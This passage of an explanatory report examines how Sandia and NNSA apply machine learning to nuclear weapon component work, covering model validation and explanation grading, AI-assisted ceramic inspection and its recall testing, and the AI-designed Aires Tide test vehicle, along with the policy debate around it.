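The document is an official strategy for one NNSA program, so its rule has more weight than the proposals of individual Sandia researchers. It leaves much to judgment, including how much validation is enough and what the human must be able to see.

The first condition is hard to meet when data are scarce. Ahrens and colleagues wrote that a complex learned model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training examples, but that NNSA has relatively few full-scale experiments. They planned to fill the gap with simulations, but a model trained on simulations can reproduce their errors, as the wing example showed.

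The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), which covers the whole department, sets the amount of oversight according to the risk of each use. Whether a use is high-impact depends partly on the consequences of failure. High-impact uses require human oversight and fail-safes. The strategy lists NNSA's work on the mathematics of verification and validation as research, which suggests that the issues behind the 2023 rule were still unresolved.

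### Grading explanations

A human in the loop needs a reason to accept or reject a prediction. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Credible* refers to a model's technical basis, such as its validation. *Trustworthy* describes the model itself, for example when its developers know its biases and have accounted for them. *Trusted* describes the decision maker, who has begun to use the model's output. Acquesta warned that people can trust a model that nobody has shown to be credible. For example, an engineer might trust a surrogate model after it gives ten good answers in a row, all for similar brackets.

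Explanations may help a reviewer notice such a problem, but they can be wrong too. Goode and colleagues therefore proposed grading them on four criteria, with levels that follow the PCMM. In shortened form:

| Criterion | Level 0: low consequence | Level 1: moderate consequence | Level 2: high consequence, model has high impact | Level 3: high consequence, decision based on model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
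| Reason for using a black-box model | Not required | Partial | Required | Rigorous |
| Explanations | None | Some | Applied and assessed | Comprehensive and assessed |
| Review | Judgment only | Informal, within the institution | Formal, by people outside the team | Independent, by another institution |
| Assumptions that the model uses sensible scientific relationships | Relied on | Many strong ones | Some | No significant ones |

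At levels 2 and 3, the explanations must cover both individual predictions and the model's overall behaviour. The first criterion lets engineers use a model they cannot interpret, but they must explain why a simpler one would be inadequate.

A typical explanation of a single prediction fits a straight line to the model's output near that point. For example, a surrogate might correctly learn that a bracket's sag is inversely proportional to the cube of its thickness, and predict a sag of 0.80 mm for a bracket 2.5 mm thick. The line shows that each extra 0.1 mm of thickness reduces the sag by about 0.096 mm, which is accurate for small changes. For a bracket 2.0 mm thick, however, the line gives a sag of 1.28 mm, while the surrogate gives 1.56 mm. A reviewer who relied on the line at that thickness would misunderstand how the surrogate behaves, even though the surrogate is working properly.

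Goode and colleagues acknowledged that explanations are approximations, that researchers had put little emphasis on assessing them, and that the field had no agreed standards. This is a serious gap in the proposal because Level 2 requires someone to assess the explanations, and two assessors could use different methods and reach different grades. Goode and colleagues still labelled the levels "current state" in *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* (March 2025), and wanted to develop new ways to measure how faithfully an explanation represents its model.

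Review could also become a bottleneck. Level 3 requires experts from another institution, and few outsiders will have both the skills and the permission to see classified data.

### Where the evidence applies

In 2025 John Jakeman of Sandia and co-authors published 16 recommendations for scientific machine learning, in four groups that cover defining the problem, verification, validation, and building credibility continuously over a model's life. GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (March 2026) reported that the work had appeared in the journal *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*. The team intended the recommendations as advice to researchers, not as a rigid checklist or NNSA policy.

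The most useful one for weapon components asks developers to specify four domains, or ranges of conditions, separately:

- In the *verification domain*, they check that the model computes its answers correctly.
- The *calibration domain* contains the data they use to fit the model, including its training data.
- In the *validation domain*, they compare predictions with independent measurements.
- The *application domain* is where engineers will use the model.

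Machine learning developers often split one dataset at random into training and test examples. Both sets then cover the same range, so a good test score gives little information about conditions outside it. Acquesta listed prediction beyond the available data as one of the requirements of Sandia's missions.

Even within its training range, a surrogate can be used outside the range where it was validated. Suppose engineers train a bracket surrogate on simulations of thicknesses from 2 to 3 mm, measure real brackets between 2.4 and 2.6 mm, and then use the surrogate for a 2.9 mm bracket. The simulations leave out the give in the real clamp, which adds 0.08 mm to the sag. This is about 9 percent of the total sag at 2.5 mm but about 14 percent at 2.9 mm, because the thicker bracket bends less while the clamp gives as much as before. The surrogate's relative error at 2.9 mm is therefore larger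 than the validation tests suggested.

### From scoping study to qualification support

Suppose engineers first want to compare several bracket shapes with a surrogate, which is a level 0 use. A surrogate trained on the rigid-clamp simulations predicts that the best shape will sag 0.80 mm, against a limit of 1.00 mm. The engineers can rely on judgment and ignore the uncertainty, because a bad choice would only mean another round of design.

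At level 1, the surrogate helps to set the dimensions. The engineers now include the variation in thickness, which gives the sag a standard deviation of 0.025 mm across brackets, and the clamp, which could add anything from 0 to 0.15 mm. The level 1 rules allow them to combine the two and treat every clamp value as equally likely. If the variation between brackets follows a bell curve, about 1 bracket in 700 will exceed the limit. The engineers also need an informal study of which inputs matter, an informal review by a colleague, and at least a partial reason for choosing a neural network over the textbook formula.

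Level 2 applies when the surrogate supports qualification alongside tests. The engineers must now keep the variation in thickness (aleatory) apart from the doubt about the clamp (epistemic). If the clamp adds c and the surrogate's prediction is too low by e, both in millimetres, the distance to the limit in standard deviations is

z = (1.00 − 0.80 − c − e) / 0.025

If c and e are both zero, z is 8 and practically no brackets fail. If the clamp adds 0.15 mm, z falls to 2 and about 1 in 44 fails. The level 1 figure of 1 in 700 was an average over these cases, so it did not show the worst one. Level 2 also requires an estimate of numerical error. If the surrogate could be 0.01 mm too low, the worst-case failure rate rises to about 1 in 18.

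The engineers can fix this by measuring the clamp, but not by training the model further on the same simulations. Suppose tests show that the clamp adds between 0.07 and 0.09 mm. In the worst case, z is now 4 and about 3 brackets in 100,000 fail. The engineers then need measurements from other brackets to validate the corrected model, because they used the first set to calibrate it. They also have to calculate how much most of the inputs matter, assess the explanations, and get a formal review from outside the team.

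Using tests alone, the engineers would need to test about 100,000 brackets without a failure to support a failure rate of 3 in 100,000. With the model, they need far fewer tests, partly because it assumes that thickness follows a bell curve out to four standard deviations, where a few dozen measured brackets provide almost no data. Level 2 permits some strong assumptions like this one. At level 3, where the decision would rest mainly on the model, the engineers would have to replace this assumption with evidence.

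## AI in ceramic inspection and test-vehicle design, 2025 to 2026

Laura McGill became Sandia's director in 2025 and prioritized digital engineering and AI. Aerospace America reported that McGill called AI "a Manhattan Project moment for us" at a press conference that May. McGill said Sandia was using AI to look for new alloys, speed up engineering and improve business operations.

NNSA pays for some of this work through the AI for Nuclear Security initiative. One project came from three engineers who had each worked at Sandia for less than five years. According to Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence*, they plan to build four tools with Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Kansas City. An AI assistant will look for formatting errors and missing parameters in the digital model that defines a part. Another will flag sensitive information in these files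 before the classification office's normal review. For systems engineers, the team wants AI to turn written documents into elements of a digital model, and to query and check existing models.

The assistant may have limited room to save time by reducing rework. In fall 2024, more than 10 percent of the designs Sandia released to Kansas City needed rework. By summer 2025, 95 percent went through the first time, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Accomplishments* (2026), which credits cooperation between teams for the improvement and does not mention AI. The assistant could still save time before a design is ready for release.

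### Inspecting ceramics

The same initiative funds a tool for inspecting the ceramic components that Sandia makes for several weapon systems. Inspectors currently examine every part by hand, spending up to an hour on each with a microscope and a small wand of light to look for hairline cracks, chips and voids. The project's leader, process engineer Jesse Adamczyk, says manual visual inspection in industry is often about 80 percent effective because people get tired and make mistakes (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections*).

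The new system takes optical and acoustic images. The optical images show the surface to a depth of a few microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The acoustic images use ultrasound, which passes through the whole part and can reveal cracks and voids inside. In Sandia National Laboratories' *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections*, Adamczyk said the team will also scan billets, the blocks from which Sandia makes the parts. Finding a defect in a billet saves the cost of turning it into a finished component.

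Software then divides each image into small patches and looks for unusual ones. Adamczyk mentioned PatchCore, a public method, as an early example of this approach. PatchCore uses a neural network that has already learned from ordinary photographs to turn each patch into a list of numbers describing features such as edges and texture. It stores lists from images of good parts. For a new patch with the list f, it searches the stored lists for the closest match, m:

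patch score = smallest |f − m|

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the stored lists are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5). A new patch at (0.3, 0.6) is 0.1 from its closest match, so it looks normal. A patch with a crack might be at (0.9, 1.3), which is 1.0 from its closest match. The score of the whole image depends mostly on its most unusual patch.

Sandia has not said which model it uses. Buntz writes that the models learn patterns from Sandia's defect data, so they may use examples of defects as well as good parts. *Automatic detection of defects in high reliability components* (2022) describes two related methods that Sandia had tried on CT scans. The first generates a defect-free version of a scan and looks for differences, much like the 2019 CT work. The second uses existing networks to build a statistical model of what is normal. Patch-based models can be as small as a gigabyte,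 so Sandia can run them on local computers. They take 50 to 200 milliseconds per image.

Operators see the original image beside a copy that highlights unusual areas. They can zoom in, measure a feature, label it as a crack, and confirm or override the software. If neither the software nor the operator can identify a feature, staff pull the part for manual examination or engineering review, so Sandia will still need some people with microscope skills.

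| | Manual inspection | New system | Status of the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per part | Up to about an hour | Minutes | Goal |
| Operator training | One to two years | About a week | Adamczyk's estimate |
| Recall | Often about 80 percent in industry | Above 99 percent | Goal |

Sandia planned to have the system running by early fall 2026, but has not announced whether it met that date.

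Much of the time saving comes from software that shows operators the images with the highest anomaly scores first. An operator can then reject a bad part within moments instead of finding the defect after 45 minutes. Good parts are harder to handle because someone has to decide when to stop looking. Adamczyk said operators will catch defects that the AI misses, but they can do so only if they also look at images with low scores.

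For example, suppose the software gives high scores to 95 percent of defects. If an operator also reviews all the other images and catches 80 percent of the defects in them, recall is 99 percent. If the operator reviews only the high-scoring images, recall cannot exceed 95 percent. The 99 percent figure is optimistic, because it assumes that a faint crack the software misses is no harder than usual for a person to see.

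### Testing for 99 percent recall

By the formula for zero-failure tests, Sandia needs to test the system on 299 defective parts without a miss to show at least 99 percent recall with 95 percent confidence.

Chips, cracks and voids are common enough to supply training examples. Other defects, such as discoloration or inclusions (bits of foreign material), might appear in one part in 1,000 or fewer. To get 299 examples of a defect that rare, Sandia would have to make about 299,000 parts. It delivered more than 18,000 weapon components of all kinds in fiscal year 2025. Even if all of them were ceramic, making 299,000 at that rate would take about 16 years.

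Combining all the defects in one test would hide the problem. If a test set has 995 common defects and 5 inclusions, a system that finds every common defect and no inclusions has a recall of 99.5 percent.

The system's measured recall also depends on how the team determines which parts are defective. If inspectors with microscopes find 80 of the 100 real defects in a batch and the new system finds the same 80, its recall is 100 percent against the inspectors' labels, but its true recall is 80 percent.

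Damaging parts on purpose helps with both problems, because staff can make as many defects as they need and know where each one is. Adamczyk said the team sometimes hits a part with a hammer or puts marks on it. The team could also use synthetic images, but currently finds it easier to damage real parts.

These defects, however, may be easier to find than natural ones. A hammer blow may leave a wider crack than machining does. A surface mark may look like discoloration in an optical image, but it is little help in judging whether ultrasound can find an inclusion deep inside the part. One criterion in the adapted PCMM is whether the data represent the relevant population, which here means the defects that production causes.

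A small difference in visibility could greatly change how many defects the system misses. Suppose it flags anything with an anomaly score above 0.5, and hammer damage has an average score of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The threshold is then four standard deviations below the average, so the system misses about 3 in 100,000 of these defects and would almost certainly pass a test with 299 of them. If natural defects have an average score of 0.7 and the same standard deviation, the system misses about 1 in 44, a recall below 98 percent.

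Sandia could check for this by comparing the system's scores on the few natural defects it has with those on artificial ones, but it has not published such a comparison. It could also make flaws in a range of sizes to find the smallest that the system reliably detects. The samples should come from many parts and be damaged in many ways, since 299 samples damaged by similar hammer blows are no more independent than the test bars that Born Qualified printed together.

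The system also needs a low false alarm rate, but neither Sandia nor Buntz reports its rate. If it flags 5 percent of good parts, an operator looking for a defect that occurs once in 1,000 parts will see about 50 false alarms for each real defect, and may start to dismiss the flags too quickly.

For now, the operator makes the final decision, which fits NNSA's 2023 rule on keeping a human in the loop. Adamczyk expects that Sandia could reconsider this "years down the road" if results are consistent and no defects get through. Sandia would have to keep checking some of the parts that the system passes to know that no defects get through. It would also have to meet the rule's other condition, that engineers restrict the AI to validated solutions.

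### Designing Aires Tide

Adamczyk's team is working with the Genesis Mission to offer its inspection software to other sites, which have different databases and computer systems. The White House launched the mission in November 2025 to connect the supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Nuclear weapons are one part of the mission. The department's 26 challenges for it include streamlining production in the nuclear enterprise (American Nuclear Society, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Horwath reported in July 2026 that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (*Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*).

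NNSA's first public demonstration of Genesis was Aires Tide, an 11-foot (3.4 m) cone-shaped vehicle for measuring the heat and vibration that a weapon would experience in flight. Sandia built it with Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and the Kansas City plant. Engineers need such measurements to design components and validate their simulations. For instance, Sandia's *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes using vibration data from a rocket flight to design non-nuclear components for the W93, a new US weapon.

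The team used AI to design the vehicle's internal structure, including where to put sensors and power connections, and to help it withstand heat and stress. Daniel Turner, Sandia's lead for the project, explained the process in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place and keeps it from overheating. The AI simulates possible designs, compares the results and offers the engineer several options. Engineers previously set up and evaluated each design themselves, which took most of their time.

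Suppose the AI compares three mounts for an instrument. Mount A weighs 2.0 kg and lets the instrument reach 80°C, B weighs 2.6 kg and keeps it at 60°C, and C weighs 2.8 kg and keeps it at 75°C. Mount B is lighter than C and keeps the instrument cooler, so the AI can discard C. The choice between A and B depends on how much weight matters compared with temperature, which is for the engineer to decide.

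A fast search makes simulation errors more important, because the design that looks best may be the one with the largest error in its favor. Suppose many designs would reach the same temperature in practice, and the simulation's errors are independent between designs, with a standard deviation of 5°C. On average, the design that looks coolest out of 10 will appear about 8°C cooler than it is, and the one that looks coolest out of 100 will appear about 13°C cooler. Testing the chosen design therefore becomes more important as the AI searches more options.

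Public accounts do not fully identify the AI the team used. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools. OpenAI has no model with that exact name, so this probably means o3, released in April 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory's partnership with OpenAI also serves Sandia and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Livermore's *AI at LLNL* says that the laboratory contributed AI-enabled payload optimization and simulation, but does not name a model. Livermore's supercomputer El Capitan ran the simulations of heat flow and vibration.

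### Printing and drop tests

After a carbon-fibre prototype in January 2026, the team printed the full-size body from Inconel, an alloy of nickel, chromium and iron. The printer used the laser process that Born Qualified had studied and made the body as seven nested pieces, which the team then separated and assembled. Printing the pieces together took less than six days, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Turner said one of the project's difficulties was sharing design files between sites, a problem Sandia's digital engineering work is meant to solve.

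In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions of the test vehicle from a balloon at about 32,000 feet (9,750 m) over the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Sensors measured shock and vibration, and the team recovered one of the vehicles. Sandia says the version it dropped on 19 May was half the full size.

These tests covered only some of the conditions the AI designed for. The drops could not show whether the design would survive the heat of re-entry, because the vehicles fell too slowly. Without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach about 440 metres per second, and the real vehicles were slower. A long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres per second, with at least 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. Engineers also need to adjust the vibration results before applying them to the full-size vehicle, because a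 half-size copy in the same material has natural frequencies twice as high and may shake strongly under conditions that hardly affect the larger one.

### How much faster and cheaper

NNSA (2026) said that the project developed a product "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Sandia's account implies a smaller gain in speed. Sandia said that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years, which makes the project nearly five times faster. If the usual two years include flight tests, the project's time should also include the drops in May, about seven months after the start, and the gain is between three and four times.

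NNSA may be comparing only the manufacturing, but it gives no baseline for either claim. Turner said Sandia has data for comparing time and cost, but gave no figures. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, also said costs were 15 times lower, but did not say whether they included staff, supercomputer time or failed designs.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed. If AI sped up only the design work, design would normally have to take at least 19 months for AI to account for the whole cut from two years to five months. Printing the body in less than a week must also have saved time, and the project's high priority may have too. NNSA credits Genesis with the development, but by Sandia's dates the work began a month before the White House launched the mission.

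Turner told SIGNAL Media that the team had put AI-based design "into production", but Sandia's release calls Aires Tide "a concept demonstrator and not for production". The team needed a few vehicles that could fly and collect data. It did not have to show that a production process makes hundreds of reliable parts, or that a part will still work after decades in storage. Aires Tide is therefore good evidence that the laboratories can make prototypes quickly, but not that they can qualify a weapon component any faster.

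Cheaper test vehicles could still help with qualification. If the 15-fold saving applied to a whole flight, the budget for two flights would pay for 30. If each flight carried a copy of the same component and every copy worked, Sandia could claim with 95 percent confidence that the component was at least about 22 percent reliable after two flights, and at least about 90.5 percent reliable after 30. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because printing does not reduce the cost of the test range or its staff.

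### The argument over faster weapons

When NNSA unveiled the vehicle in June 2026, administrator Brandon Williams compared the milestone to the Manhattan Project and said the United States was in an AI race with China, according to Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026).

Williams (2026) set out the case in more detail in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. Warheads take years to develop, but threats can change faster. Williams wants NNSA to be able to design weapons for particular needs, beyond those already planned, quickly enough to influence an adversary's decisions. Rivals who know the United States can do this will have less reason to seek an advantage with new weapons of their own. Williams therefore calls the competition a "capabilities race" rather than an arms race. AI would support weapon designers without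 replacing them, and only the president would decide on the weapons' use.

The argument depends on rivals believing that the United States can field a new weapon quickly. Aires Tide is weak evidence of this, because a weapon would also have to go through qualification. Rivals might also respond by trying to develop their own weapons faster. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, written for the Arms Control Association, Kimball says that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals, including with "more usable" weapons for regional wars, and warns of a more dangerous era without new restraints. Kimball is writing about AI's wider effect on nuclear risk and does not discuss Aires Tide.

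Other critics are worried about safety and oversight. Scientific American reported that Genesis plans include using AI in safety planning at high-hazard weapons facilities, under the heading "removing red tape". Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, argued in its *Letter to the Editor, Pleasanton Weekly* that AI may miss failing equipment, poor training or too few staff in an ageing facility. The group also fears that AI could help Livermore design weapons faster while avoiding public oversight, and make its decisions harder for outsiders to challenge. The letter is about Livermore and contains no evidence of a failure at Sandia, but its concern about secrecy applies to Aires Tide, because outsiders cannot check the claimed savings until NNSA publishes the costs and schedules behind them.
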